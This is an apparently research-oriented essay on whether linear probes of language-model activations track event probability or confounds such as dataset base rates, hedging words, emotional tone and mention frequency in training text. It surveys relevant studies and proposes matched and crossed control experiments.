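In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic regression probe to decode whether an answer was factually correct from the activations of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model. They trained it on TruthfulQA, a popular test of truthfulness. The probe was 82% accurate on held-out TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets, where chance was 50%. Asking the model whether each answer was right gave about 63% accuracy on both TruthfulQA and the other datasets, so outside TruthfulQA the probe was less accurate than asking the model.

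The failure suggests that the probe relied heavily on features of TruthfulQA, but accuracy may exaggerate the failure. A probe can rank answers well on a new dataset and still misclassify half of them if its cut-off is in the wrong place. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, would distinguish poor ranking from a misplaced cut-off.

Liu and colleagues then trained on more than 40 datasets and tested on kinds of task that the training data didn't include. Accuracy rose to about 70%. Variety mattered more than quantity, since an average of ten examples per dataset was enough for good performance. A quirk of any one dataset is therefore unlikely to explain the result. However, GPT-4 had written convincing false answers for many of the datasets that came with only correct ones. A probe could transfer between those datasets by distinguishing machine-written answers from the originals, without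 detecting whether an answer was correct. That wouldn't help on the multiple-choice datasets, where the false answers were existing wrong options, so separate scores for the two kinds of dataset would help test this explanation.

*No Answer Needed* uses linear probes on the activations at the end of a question, before the model begins its answer, to predict whether that answer will be right. Probes trained on trivia worked on varied knowledge datasets, for models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but did worse on questions that required mathematical reasoning. The paper concludes that the probes found a deeper signal than spurious features of one dataset. That seems right, but they could still be reading a correlate of correctness that all the knowledge datasets share, such as how obscure the question is. Obscure questions are harder in any trivia quiz, so a probe that detected obscurity would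 transfer from one quiz to another. It might well fail on mathematics, where difficulty depends more on the number and kind of steps. The weaker results on mathematics are equally consistent with a model that represents whether it has the relevant knowledge but not whether it will make a mistake in calculation.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on simple true and false statements and tested them on question answering. Probes on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model transferred to MMLU (an exam-style test), to trivia, and to questions about a passage in the prompt. Transfer to negated statements depended on the model. It failed on all six topics for the smallest Llama 2 and succeeded on all six for the largest instruction-tuned Llama 3.1, but any AUROC above 0.5, the chance level, counted as success.

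The MMLU test controls for base rates particularly well because each question supplied one correct and one incorrect answer, so recognising an easy question or a familiar subject couldn't help a probe tell them apart. Probes trained on simple statements generally had higher AUROCs than probes trained on MMLU itself, so they are unlikely to have been exploiting MMLU's quirks.

A base rate could more easily explain the probe's result on the trivia test. Bao and colleagues drew 20 answers per question from the model, and 55% were correct. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, of which 64% were correct, so it accepted about 93% of the correct answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones. Some questions are easier than others, so each question has its own base rate of correct answers, just as a forecasting topic has a base rate of events. A probe could therefore raise accuracy among the accepted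 answers by accepting all answers to easy questions. Comparing only answers to the same question would show whether the probe can also tell correct answers from wrong ones.

Transfer is good evidence against a correlate that exists in one dataset, but not against one that predicts the label in the same direction in all of them. Forecasting questions probably have such a correlate, since those about a change tend to resolve "no" on most platforms. A probe that detected whether a question describes a change could transfer from Polymarket to Metaculus and from politics to sport. A dataset of news-based questions, where unusual changes often resolve "yes", would not distinguish this probe from one that read event probability. Both would do badly, because the questions were chosen to cover events that happened, however unlikely they had been. A better test would include likely changes and unlikely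 continuations, such as a minister remaining in office after the date their resignation takes effect.

### Is a base rate part of the probability?

In these controls, base rates are a confound, but good forecasters rely on them. For the French temperature questions, Murphy's system submits the share of past years in which the temperature on the same calendar date was above the threshold. It doesn't use the language model here because the model's reasoning didn't improve on that forecast. On Murphy's scale, the system scored 60.8 on these questions, compared with 51.0 for Cassi, one of the best competing systems. Its forecast is a base rate, and a probe with the same readouts should still count as tracking how likely the event was.

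The formula for correcting a balanced readout likewise combines a group's odds with evidence about the individual case, and leaving out either gives the wrong probability. A probe with a within-group AUROC of 0.5 has no detectable information for ranking the events in each group, but it may still correctly assign a low probability to tenfold increases in conflict, which almost never happen.

The opposing argument is that a table of topics and their base rates could produce the same readouts, yet nobody would say the table estimates the chance of a particular event. Such a table can even be perfectly calibrated. Paleka and colleagues describe a conclave of 100 cardinals, where a forecaster who gives each a 1% chance of becoming pope is exactly right on average. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the others. The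 second forecaster is less well calibrated on these 100 questions but much more useful to someone asking about one cardinal, because only the second has information that distinguishes between cardinals. Its AUROC is 0.98, against 0.5 for the first.

However, whether information counts as a base rate or as knowledge about a case depends on how the researcher defines the groups. If "front-runner" were one of the groups, the second forecaster's within-group AUROC would also fall to 0.5, because it gives all five front-runners the same chance. What had counted as knowledge about individual cardinals would then count as a base rate. A within-group score therefore measures information beyond the chosen groups, so researchers have to report which groups they used.

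For a claim about the language model, it matters more where the base rate came from. If a probe learned from its labels that swimming records usually stand, its readouts are not evidence that the model encodes this. If a probe trained only on elections and interest rates gave readouts near 0 for new vaccines and near 1 for swimming records, it couldn't have learned those rates from labels on the same topics. The researcher would still need to check that the probe hadn't learned from the election questions that the answer to a question containing "still" is usually "yes".

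## Could the probe be reading hedging words or emotional tone?

A report on the central bank might call a rate cut "likely", "on the cards" or "feared", and a probe can use these words to predict whether the bank will cut rates. Controls for base rates don't prevent this, because the wording varies even among questions that share a topic and template.

### The same word from an analyst and a columnist

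A forecaster should pay attention to "likely" only if the speaker uses it more often for events that go on to happen. The relevant quantity is a ratio:

P(speaker says "likely", if the event will happen) / P(speaker says "likely", if it won't).

Suppose an analyst says "likely" before 80% of the rate cuts that happen and before 20% of those that don't. The ratio of these percentages is 4, and multiplying the earlier odds of a cut by this ratio gives the new odds, so the word raises an even chance to 80%. A columnist who says "likely" 60% of the time, whether or not a cut follows, has a ratio of 1, so the word reflects the columnist's style and should not change the odds.

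A probe may respond to the word the same way in both cases. It may even respond when the word concerns another event, as in "The finance minister is likely to resign. The central bank will cut its interest rate in September." One test is to move the hedge to a sentence about something unrelated and see whether the readout for the rate cut changes. If it does, the probe is responding to the hedge regardless of which event it describes.

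Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, distinguish weakeners ("I think"), strengtheners ("undoubtedly"), verbs that presuppose a claim is true ("we realize") and markers that name a source ("Wikipedia says"). They inserted 50 such expressions before the answers to trivia questions and measured how often GPT models answered correctly. On one question set, GPT-3 got 42% right after "I'm certain it's" and 56% right after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Across four question sets, accuracy averaged 47% with weakeners and 40% with strengtheners.

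Zhou and colleagues also found that, in a popular training dataset, uncertain phrases tend to appear in answers on question-and-answer websites, while confident ones tend to appear in questions. A hedge may therefore carry information about the type of text as well as the claim. These experiments used older models and measured the accuracy of answers rather than event probability, but a probe could rely on the same kind of association.

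### Asserted probability can be the better predictor

The probability a text asserts can differ from the language model's own estimate. If well-informed people wrote the hedges, the asserted probability may predict the outcome better than the model's estimate does. If it does, training the probe will favour the asserted probability, because better predictions of the labels give lower cross-entropy.

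Suppose 85% of the events that reporters call "likely" happen, and 15% of those they call "unlikely" do. A probe that returns 0.85 for the first word and 0.15 for the second is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of about 0.13. That is an excellent score for forecasts of real events, but it depends entirely on the reporters' judgments, which the probe picks up from their hedging words. The same method would not work on a question with no hedges.

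Adding a hedge can also change what a sentence claims. In *On Fact and Frequency*, van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025) took false statements about the climate that each of three language models had correctly classified as false, and reworded them to express uncertainty. The models then stopped classifying about 25% of the statements as false, or about 50% when the rewording used phrases such as "it is believed". Some of these changes may be correct. As van de Sande and colleagues point out, "Some people believe the earth is flat" is true as a statement about people's beliefs. "Analysts believe that the bank will cut its rate" can also be true even if the bank doesn't cut. Someone testing an event-probability probe has to specify that the target is the cut, because a probe that decodes the truth of the whole sentence should give a different readout.

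### The score that words alone can reach

To measure how much the wording alone could explain, researchers usually train a classifier on word counts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which decodes whether a prompt is unsafe, describes the standard method. Each text becomes a list with one number per vocabulary word, recording how often the word occurs, scaled down for words that appear in most texts. A logistic regression then learns one weight per word, which makes it the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, but with word counts in place of activations. The study also tried pairs of adjacent words, fragments of three to five characters, and text length alone, and used the best of these classifiers as its baseline.

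*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe's accuracy as evidence of information inside the model only if it exceeds the accuracy of both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label. It reports the probe's margin over the stronger of the two. In the 200 invented news items where "likely" predicts 90% of the outcomes, a text classifier would quickly learn to use that word, so a probe with 90% accuracy would have a margin of zero.

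A clinical study shows how much this control can matter. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) used linear probes to decode how strong the evidence for a medical claim was, on a four-level scale. Across 22 models, the probes easily beat probes trained on shuffled labels, with a median AUROC of 0.718 compared with 0.448. But after comparing the probes with classifiers that saw only the words, Tayebi Arasteh concluded that the signal is largely lexical. The probes also failed to transfer to other topics and grading frameworks.

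Two other results suggest that the probes were mostly picking up on wording. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the best probe score (0.757), which would be odd if the probes depended on medical knowledge. Evidence strength was also correlated with the source of the claim, since nearly all the claims with very weak evidence came from one database of trial reports.

Probes for other properties do beat word counts. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) decodes which reasoning operation a model is carrying out in a stretch of text. Its probes beat the best text classifier overall in all three models, but word counts did slightly better for decomposition, where a problem is split into parts, because models use stock phrases for that step. A probe for event probability could similarly beat word counts overall but do no better on a topic such as weather, if the forecasters'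 phrases there are just as predictive as the activations.

A probe outperforming a text classifier is weaker evidence if the classifier had too little training data. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found that a word-count classifier for toxic language had an AUROC of 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled examples but 0.836 with 500. A set of a few hundred forecasting questions might contain "on the cards" only twice, too few times for the classifier to learn what it means. The language model may already represent the phrase much like "likely", so a probe could beat the classifier just by recognising more hedges.

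Word counts also ignore how words combine. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* gives "not bad" as an example from sentiment, and "far from likely" poses the same problem here. A stronger baseline can use word sequences or a sentence embedding, which is a vector that a separate network computes to summarise a sentence. *Structured but Silent* (2026) decodes which capabilities a user's request calls for. It compared its probes with both baselines on 220 requests whose wording pointed to the wrong answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes beat word counts by 12 to 23 percentage points on the three dimensions it decoded. A comparable test for event probability would use improbable events described in confident language and probable events described with heavy hedging.

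Like the DeBERTa classifier for forecasting questions, a sentence-embedding network may have learned something about likelihood, so failing to beat it wouldn't prove that a probe reads only wording. Tayebi Arasteh avoided this problem by comparing pairs of claims whose word counts are almost identical but whose evidence differs in strength. A word-count classifier can do no better than chance on such pairs, so a probe that orders them correctly must be using something other than word counts.

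### Deleting hedges, and what deletion does to the sentence

The next step is to remove the hedging words and test the probe again, but even long lists of these words are incomplete. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) compiles 134 single-word cues and 45 longer ones. It also cites a sentence from earlier work that expresses considerable uncertainty without a hedge: "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship." Similarly, "the bank's governor has cleared her diary for the announcement" makes a decision sound probable without using any word on such a list.

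Deleting a hedging word can also strengthen the claim. "The bank will likely cut its rate" becomes "The bank will cut its rate", and "The bank is unlikely to cut its rate" becomes "The bank is to cut its rate", which means nearly the opposite. The edited text still conveys a probability, often a higher one.

Replacing each hedge with a blank avoids this, but the blank can become a cue. If a blank replaces only "likely" in the invented news items, it appears in exactly the items where the word did, and a probe that detects the blank is still 90% accurate. Blanks have to replace both positive and negative hedges, and items without hedges need a blank too. The researcher can also rewrite the whole clause neutrally instead, for example as "An analyst commented on whether the bank will cut its rate".

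A lower score on the edited text doesn't prove that the probe was matching cues, because the analyst's opinion was real evidence and any good forecaster would do worse without it. A score that barely changes is easier to interpret. If a text classifier trained on the edited text does poorly, then the probe didn't rely on the hedging words.

Training and testing probes on text with and without hedges helps show why a probe fails. If a probe trained on hedged news items fails on hedge-free items, but a probe trained on hedge-free items succeeds on them, the activations contain other information about the outcome. The first probe did not learn to use it because the hedges were easier to use. If both probes fail on hedge-free items, the model may have no useful estimate, or the remaining text may contain too little information to form one.

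### Reading the activations before the hedge

The models in these studies process text from left to right, so the activations at a token can't depend on later tokens. In "The central bank will cut its interest rate in September, which analysts consider likely", a probe that reads the activations at "September" can't be responding to "likely". The experimenter can put the evidence first, then the event, then the hedge, and compare readouts before and after the hedge. This uses the original text and needs no list of cues, as long as no cue comes before the first readout.

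Applying the probe to a neutral token after the hedge doesn't offer the same protection. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that models store information about sentiment at commas and names, which have no emotional content of their own. Removing the sentiment direction at every token eliminated 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. Removing it only at commas caused nearly half that loss. A model might store information about hedges in the same way, so a probe applied to the final full stop could still be detecting "likely" from the start of the sentence.

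Reading too early can also mislead, because the model may not have computed its estimate yet. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) located the information behind a model's stated confidence in its answer by adding a vector to the activations at one position at a time. Adding the vector just after the answer raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Adding it at the next position or at the first token of the answer had no effect. A low score before the hedge could therefore mean that the probe depended on the hedge, or that the experimenter read the wrong token.

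### Crossing hedges with chances

The most informative test makes the hedge and the chance vary independently. A bag holds ten marbles, of which either nine or one are red, and the text states the number. A passer-by who hasn't looked in the bag says that drawing red is "likely" or "unlikely". The experimenter records a probe's readout for "The next marble is red" in many versions of each case. Suppose these are the averages:

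| | Passer-by says "likely" | Passer-by says "unlikely" |
|---|---|---|
| High chance (nine red) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Low chance (one red) | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The chance effect is the average change when the chance goes from low to high and the hedge stays the same:

((0.80 − 0.55) + (0.50 − 0.25))/2 = 0.25.

The hedge effect is the average change when the hedge goes from "unlikely" to "likely" and the chance stays the same:

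((0.80 − 0.50) + (0.55 − 0.25))/2 = 0.30.

The probe responds to the chance, but slightly more to the hedging word in an uninformed remark. The correct probability is 0.9 with nine red marbles and 0.1 with one, so the chance effect should be 0.80 and the hedge effect zero. When the two conflict, the probe ranks the cases in the wrong order, with a higher readout for one red marble and "likely" (0.55) than for nine and "unlikely" (0.50).

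Ordinary text would hide the hedge's effect on the readout, since people mostly call probable events likely and improbable ones unlikely. In a dataset with only those two combinations, the average readouts would be 0.80 and 0.25, and the probe could have an AUROC close to 1, even though more than half of the 0.55 gap would come from the hedge.

In these figures, the hedge raises the readout by 0.30 whether the chance is low or high. But the average effect would also be 0.30 if the hedge raised the readout by 0.60 when the chance was low and had no effect when it was high.

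A second version of the experiment tests whether the model treats the hedge as evidence. The text no longer states the number of red marbles, and the speaker has either counted them or never seen the bag. The word "likely" should raise the readout a lot if the speaker has counted the marbles and hardly at all if the speaker has never seen the bag. A probe that responds only to the word would show the same increase in both cases. This comparison is closer to real forecasting, where ignoring an informed analyst's opinion would be a mistake.

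### A direction for expressed uncertainty

One can also look for hedging directly in the activations, instead of testing the readout. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, did this for the uncertainty a model expresses when answering trivia questions. They collected several answers to each question and had a larger model score how much doubt each answer expressed. They then computed a difference vector between the activations at the last token of the questions whose answers expressed the most doubt and those whose answers expressed the least.

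The directions from three question sets were very similar in the middle and later layers. Adding the direction to the activations made the answers more hesitant and subtracting it made them more assertive, but a random vector didn't have these effects. On one question set, the average doubt that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model expressed in its wrong answers rose from 0.37 to 0.54 with the direction, but only to 0.38 with random vectors.

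Ji and colleagues compared this expressed doubt with semantic uncertainty, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. To calculate it, one samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes −Σ p log p over the groups, where p is each group's share. Ten equivalent answers give 0. Five of one and five of another give about 0.69. If models worded their answers according to this variation, the two measures would correlate strongly. The correlations were:

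| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Some of the weakest correlations may be artefacts of refusals. A model that answers "I don't know" every time expresses great doubt, but its answers don't vary, so its semantic uncertainty is zero. The smaller Llama model refused to answer 43% of the PopQA questions, compared with 5% on TriviaQA. But Mistral refused only 15% on PopQA, and its correlation was still just 0.15. How doubtful an answer sounds is therefore a poor guide to how much the answers vary, at least in the smaller models.

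Both measures concern a model's answers, so they are closer to answer confidence than to event probability. But a probe trained on forecasting questions could find a similar direction if the model is about to answer some of them hesitantly. The probe would then be reading the tone of the coming answer, even when the question contains no hedging words.

### Making a model hedge about kindling

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, studied something closer to event probability, using short stories in which a pencil is in one of three boxes. The model should say where the pencil "is" if the story rules out two boxes, and where it "might" be if the story rules out only one. They used transcoders, which are networks that re-express a layer's computation as many features, with only a few active at once. In Qwen3-4B, they found 20 features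 that were more active in the uncertain stories and pushed the model towards "might" and "could".

Suppressing these features reduced the share of correctly hedged answers from 99% to 0%. Boosting them corrected 32 of 34 overly assertive answers and turned 30 of 82 unjustified answers into "I don't know". But when the model gave its confidence as a number from 1 to 5, boosting the features corrected only 1 of 241 errors. Mazzaccara and colleagues attribute this to the model already putting about 95% of its probability on the top score. Changing how a model words its uncertainty therefore doesn't necessarily change the number it reports.

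They then boosted the same features while the model answered questions about 70 probable and 70 improbable events from the plausibility dataset that Lepori and colleagues used. Another language model rated how certain the answers sounded. For probable events, some answers moved from "somewhat certain" to "somewhat uncertain", the "very certain" ones did not change, and stronger boosts had no further effect. For improbable events, stronger boosts made more answers sound uncertain. The answer about whether someone could start a fire using kindling changed from "someone can" to "someone could".

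Boosting the features made the model's answer about kindling less confident without changing how well kindling starts fires, so the features clearly affect wording. The different response for improbable events might mean that the features interact with the model's representation of plausibility, or answers about those events might have had more room to become less certain. The experiment changed the model's answers but didn't decode plausibility, so it doesn't show whether a plausibility vector relies on these features. One could test this by applying an event-probability probe while boosting the features. If the probe's output for the kindling event fell as the wording became less confident, the probe would be reading expression rather than probability.

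The pencil stories also don't separate event probability from uncertainty. With one box left, the chance of the pencil being there is 1, and with two left it is 1/2, so greater uncertainty always means a lower chance. This doesn't hold for chances below one half, since an event with a 10% chance is as uncertain as one with a 90% chance. Adding events with low chances would separate the two, because an event-probability readout should rise as the chance goes from 10% to 50% to 90%, while an uncertainty readout should be highest at 50%.

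### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for one direction that predicts whether a model will answer correctly and another that predicts the confidence it states. For accuracy, they had each model answer each question 50 times and trained a linear regression to predict the share of correct answers. For stated confidence, they used a prompt that asked only how confident the model was that it could solve the problem. On test questions, the regressions explained 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity between the two weight vectors stayed below 0.04 in every layer, not much more than expected from two random directions.

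But probes with nearly orthogonal weights can still have related readouts. Suppose two entries of the activation vector are always equal. A probe that uses only the first has weights (1, 0), and a probe that uses only the second has weights (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is zero, but they always return the same number. Miao and Ungar recognised that one pair of directions might be misleading, so they also compared sets of ten directions for each property. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, compared with about 79 for random sets. Correlating the two readouts on the same questions would test more directly whether they are related.

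The relationship also depended on the prompt. Using differences between group averages instead of regressions, the cosine similarity was as high as 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it rated its confidence and solved the problem in one response. So a probe that is independent of stated confidence under one prompt may not be independent under another.

To find the confidence direction, they presented each question with 11 different notes that encouraged more or less confidence. Within each question, they subtracted the average activations for low stated confidence from those for high stated confidence, which cancels out topic and difficulty. Doing this with forecasting questions would give a direction for expressed confidence while the event stays the same. An event-probability probe could then be compared with that direction.

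A probe trained on accuracy can track something other than accuracy. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained such a probe on a model's first answers to trivia questions, froze it, and applied it again after a user asked the model to reconsider. In Qwen2.5-7B, the readout rose on 79 of 80 questions where the model repeated a wrong answer. It also rose when the model switched to the correct answer after being told it. Tran concludes that the readout is associated with the model keeping its answer, though the pattern did not hold on held-out questions for four other models. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) makes a similar claim about the confidence that models state in words. A probe for event probability may likewise be reading the model's commitment to its forecast.

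### How good and bad news come to differ in likelihood

Emotional tone correlates with event probability partly because of which events are chosen. Forecasting questions about bad outcomes often concern disasters, which are rare, while many good outcomes are planned, such as opening a bridge or launching a satellite. Suppose that 5 of 100 questions about disasters and 70 of 100 questions about planned achievements resolve "yes". A probe that only distinguished bad news from good would have an AUROC of about 0.85 for predicting how these 200 questions resolve.

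Models could also treat good and bad outcomes differently even when they are equally likely. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, for the probability that it would fail. They scored each scenario as

P(success) − (100 − P(failure)),

with probabilities in per cent. They interpret positive scores as optimism and found them in 14 models, with averages up to 16.6. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative averages, −5.1 and −7.7. When the scenario stated the base rate, every model repeated it and the score was zero.

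The score can be rearranged as P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which stays the same if the two answers are swapped, so it doesn't measure optimism. A model that gives success an 80% chance and failure 20% when the real chances are even is optimistic, but it scores 0. A model that gives one outcome 60% and the other 55% scores 15, whichever outcome is the good one. The results show that models give incompatible probabilities to an event and its opposite, not that they favour good outcomes.

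Cho and Koshiyama also added a sentence of context to the prompt. Good context raised two models' estimates by 13 to 15 points, and bad context lowered them by 7 to 10. But a sentence such as "The founder has 10 years of industry experience" is both positive in tone and a reason to expect success, so this doesn't isolate tone either.

The evidence that a probe could find tone in the activations is stronger. In the study of sentiment at commas, a single direction captured most of the difference between positive and negative text. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) decoded which of ten emotions a description conveyed with 63.6% accuracy, where chance was 10%. A word-count classifier reached 54.6%, so word counts alone give over 80% of the probe's advantage over chance. A text classifier is therefore a useful first control for tone as well. Lepori and colleagues' probable–improbable vector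 tracked ratings of likelihood more closely than ratings of emotional valence, but we can't tell from those ratings what a probe trained on forecasting questions has learned.

Tone and hedging may also vary together, especially in text written by language models. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, had nine models describe known probabilities with phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The setting, which ranged from restaurant recommendations to cancer prediction, affected how well the phrases followed the numbers. They also cite earlier work in which models explained probabilities less often when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. If a model writes the test items, it may therefore hedge the same probability differently in an item about a holiday and one about a tumour.

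### The same chance, wanted and unwanted

Crossing desirability with chance works in the same way as crossing it with hedges. A box holds ten tickets, and Mia draws one:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| High chance | Nine tickets win a holiday | Nine tickets carry a fine |
| Low chance | One ticket wins a holiday | One ticket carries a fine |

The correct readout for both "Mia wins a holiday" and "Mia gets a fine" is 0.9 in the top row and 0.1 in the bottom row. If the average readouts were 0.85 for the holiday and 0.65 for the fine in the top row, and 0.35 and 0.15 in the bottom row, the chance effect would be 0.50 and the desirability effect 0.20. Such a probe would mostly follow the chance, but would overrate pleasant outcomes relative to unpleasant ones.

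This design still uses different words for the two outcomes, and "holiday" and "fine" differ in more than desirability. An event that is good for one person and bad for another avoids this problem. A rate cut, for example, helps someone with a variable mortgage and hurts someone living off savings. Each version of the text can describe the same economic data and the same possible cut, then add a remark from either a hopeful borrower or a worried saver. If neither has inside information, the chance of a cut is the same in both versions. To vary tone separately, the saver can mention the cut calmly in one version and in a panic in another. The readout is responding to emotion if it falls when the saver panics, and to who stands to gain if it differs between a calm borrower and a calm saver.

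## Could the probe be reading mention frequency or the probability of the text?

Mention frequency and text probability can both influence the activations, and both correlate with event probability often enough that a probe can score well by reading either one. Unlike hedging words, they can't be spotted by reading the prompt.

### Fallen bridges and punctual elections

Suppose 10 of 100,000 bridges collapse in a year, so the event probability for any one bridge is 0.01%. Mention frequency differs from this because newspapers write about every collapse and almost never report that a bridge is still standing. Text probability differs from both. After "The bridge", the word "collapsed" is a fairly easy guess, but "remained standing throughout the year" isn't, even though it is true of nearly every bridge.

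These invented figures compare bridge collapses with elections that take place on schedule:

| | Bridge collapses | Election takes place on schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which it happens | 10 of 100,000 | 98 of 100 |
| Articles about each such case | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Articles about each case in which it doesn't | 0.01 | 5,000 |
| Event probability | 0.01% | 98% |
| Share of articles in which it happens | 91% | 91% |

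A probe that read the share of coverage in which an event happens would return 0.91 for both. The general rule is easiest to write in odds:

odds in the text = odds in the world × (articles per case that happens)/(articles per case that doesn't).

This coverage ratio is 100,000 for bridges and 1/5 for elections. The odds in the text match the odds in the world only if writers give both outcomes equal attention.

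Reporting bias is the tendency of people to write about new or unusual things and leave out what everybody takes for granted. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) credits the observation to a 2013 paper by Gordon and Van Durme. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) concludes from it that how often events are reported is not a robust guide to how often they happen.

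Frequency can also match how likely something is. The 2024 paper gives the example that "actor" occurs more often with "award" than with "battle", so a model could learn from word counts alone that actors are more likely to win awards. A model may also correct for bias in news coverage, since its training text includes engineering statistics too. A test is therefore needed to tell whether its activations track how often an event is mentioned or how likely it is.

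### How mention frequency affects linear representations

The closest evidence on mention frequency concerns factual relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied whether a single linear map could stand in for a model's computation of such facts. For "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the activation vector for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer and o the final vector from which the model predicts "trumpet". The approximation is

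o ≈ Ws + b,

with the same W and b for every musician. To find W, they measured how small changes in s change o, averaged this over eight examples, and rescaled the result. They then used the map to edit the vector for Miles Davis so that the model should answer "guitar" instead. The share of such edits that work is the map's causality score.

Merullo and colleagues compared these scores with counts of how often the subject and object appear together in the training text. They had already dropped one relation, the continent a landmark is on, because 74% of the answers were Antarctica, another case of the base-rate problem. Across the remaining 24 relations and several stages of training, co-occurrence had a correlation of 0.82 with causality, compared with 0.66 for counts of the subject alone and 0.59 for counts of the object alone.

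The average causality score exceeded 0.9 once a relation's subjects and objects co-occurred, on average, about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. It didn't matter when in training the co-occurrences came. A relation that passed the threshold early already had a good linear map at an early checkpoint. The thresholds suggest that larger models need fewer examples, but Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to establish this.

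If event probability behaves the same way, a linear probe will work better on events that appear often in the training text. A low score on obscure events would then be weak evidence that the model has no estimate for them. In OLMo-7B, stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, and the causality score was 44%. The model still named the right constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples, so it had knowledge that one linear map didn't capture. Researchers can check for this by reporting a probe's score separately for rarely and frequently mentioned events.

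### Predicting frequency from the representations

A probe can use mention frequency only if the activations contain information about it. Merullo and colleagues found indirect evidence that they do. They trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to estimate how often a term such as "The Beatles" occurs in the language model's training text. Its inputs included the causality score and other measures of how well the linear map worked for each example. On relations not used to train the random forest, about 70% of its estimates for objects were within a factor of ten of the true count.

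The average error was 2.1 in natural logarithms, or a factor of about 8. A forest given only the model's accuracy and the log probability of the correct answer had an average error of 4.2, or a factor of about 67, hardly better than guessing the average. Text probability was therefore a poor guide to mention frequency here, so controlling for one does not control for the other.

The estimates carried over between models to some extent. A forest fitted to OLMo-7B estimated 65% of GPT-J's object counts to within a factor of ten, compared with 42% for log probability and accuracy and 31% for guessing the average. When the forest was fitted to GPT-J and applied to OLMo-7B, the figures were 49%, 41% and 41%. Individual estimates could be far off. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the forest estimated 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and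 131 when it was about Prince Harry's.

This threatens an event-probability probe less than it may seem to. The forest combined measurements of a map fitted to a whole relation, whereas a probe gets one activation vector, and nobody showed that a linear probe can read a count from one vector. The count that matters most for an event is usually how often two terms appear together, such as "central bank" and "cut", and the forest's estimates of those counts were barely better than guessing the average. A researcher can test the threat by training a second linear probe to predict the logarithm of each event's count.

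### Counting mentions and matching events

Counting requires a model with public training text. The OLMo models come with a corpus called Dolma and GPT-J with one called the Pile. The procedure could be:

1. List search terms for each event, including synonyms. For a rate cut, these would include "central bank" and the bank's own name, combined with "cut", "lower" and "reduce".
2. Count the passages in which the terms occur together. *What's in My Big Data?* is a search tool that does this by document. Merullo and colleagues wrote a program that counts within the exact sequences used in training, and it searched about 2 trillion tokens for 10,000 terms in around a day on 900 processors. The two sets of counts were very close, although documents gave slightly higher ones, because two terms far apart in a long document may never share a training sequence.
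3. Read a sample of the passages. "The central bank refused to cut its rate" contains the same terms as a report of a cut. Merullo and colleagues could treat a passage with both "France" and "Paris" as a mention of the fact, but a passage with both "bridge" and "collapse" may be about a repair that prevented one.
4. Take the logarithm of each count, since the difference between 10 and 100 mentions is probably more important than the difference between 10,010 and 10,100.
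5. Pair each event that happened with one that didn't and has a similar count, for example within a factor of two. Leave out events without a partner.
6. Compute the AUROC of the count alone on the matched set. It should be close to 0.5.

Suppose the mention count alone has an AUROC of 0.70 on the full set and 0.51 after matching, while the probe's AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.62. Much of the probe's score then probably came from frequency or something correlated with it. If the probe's AUROC instead stays at 0.79, frequency explains very little of its score. A fall is harder to interpret than a steady score, because the events that could be matched may also be harder to forecast.

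Matching events on a noisy mention count does not fully control for mention frequency. Search terms miss paraphrases, so every count is too low by an unknown amount. If likely events generally get more coverage than unlikely ones, then among events with the same low count, the likely ones will tend to have more coverage that the search missed. The probe could still use this difference. Carefully checking the counts for a sample of events would show how large it is.

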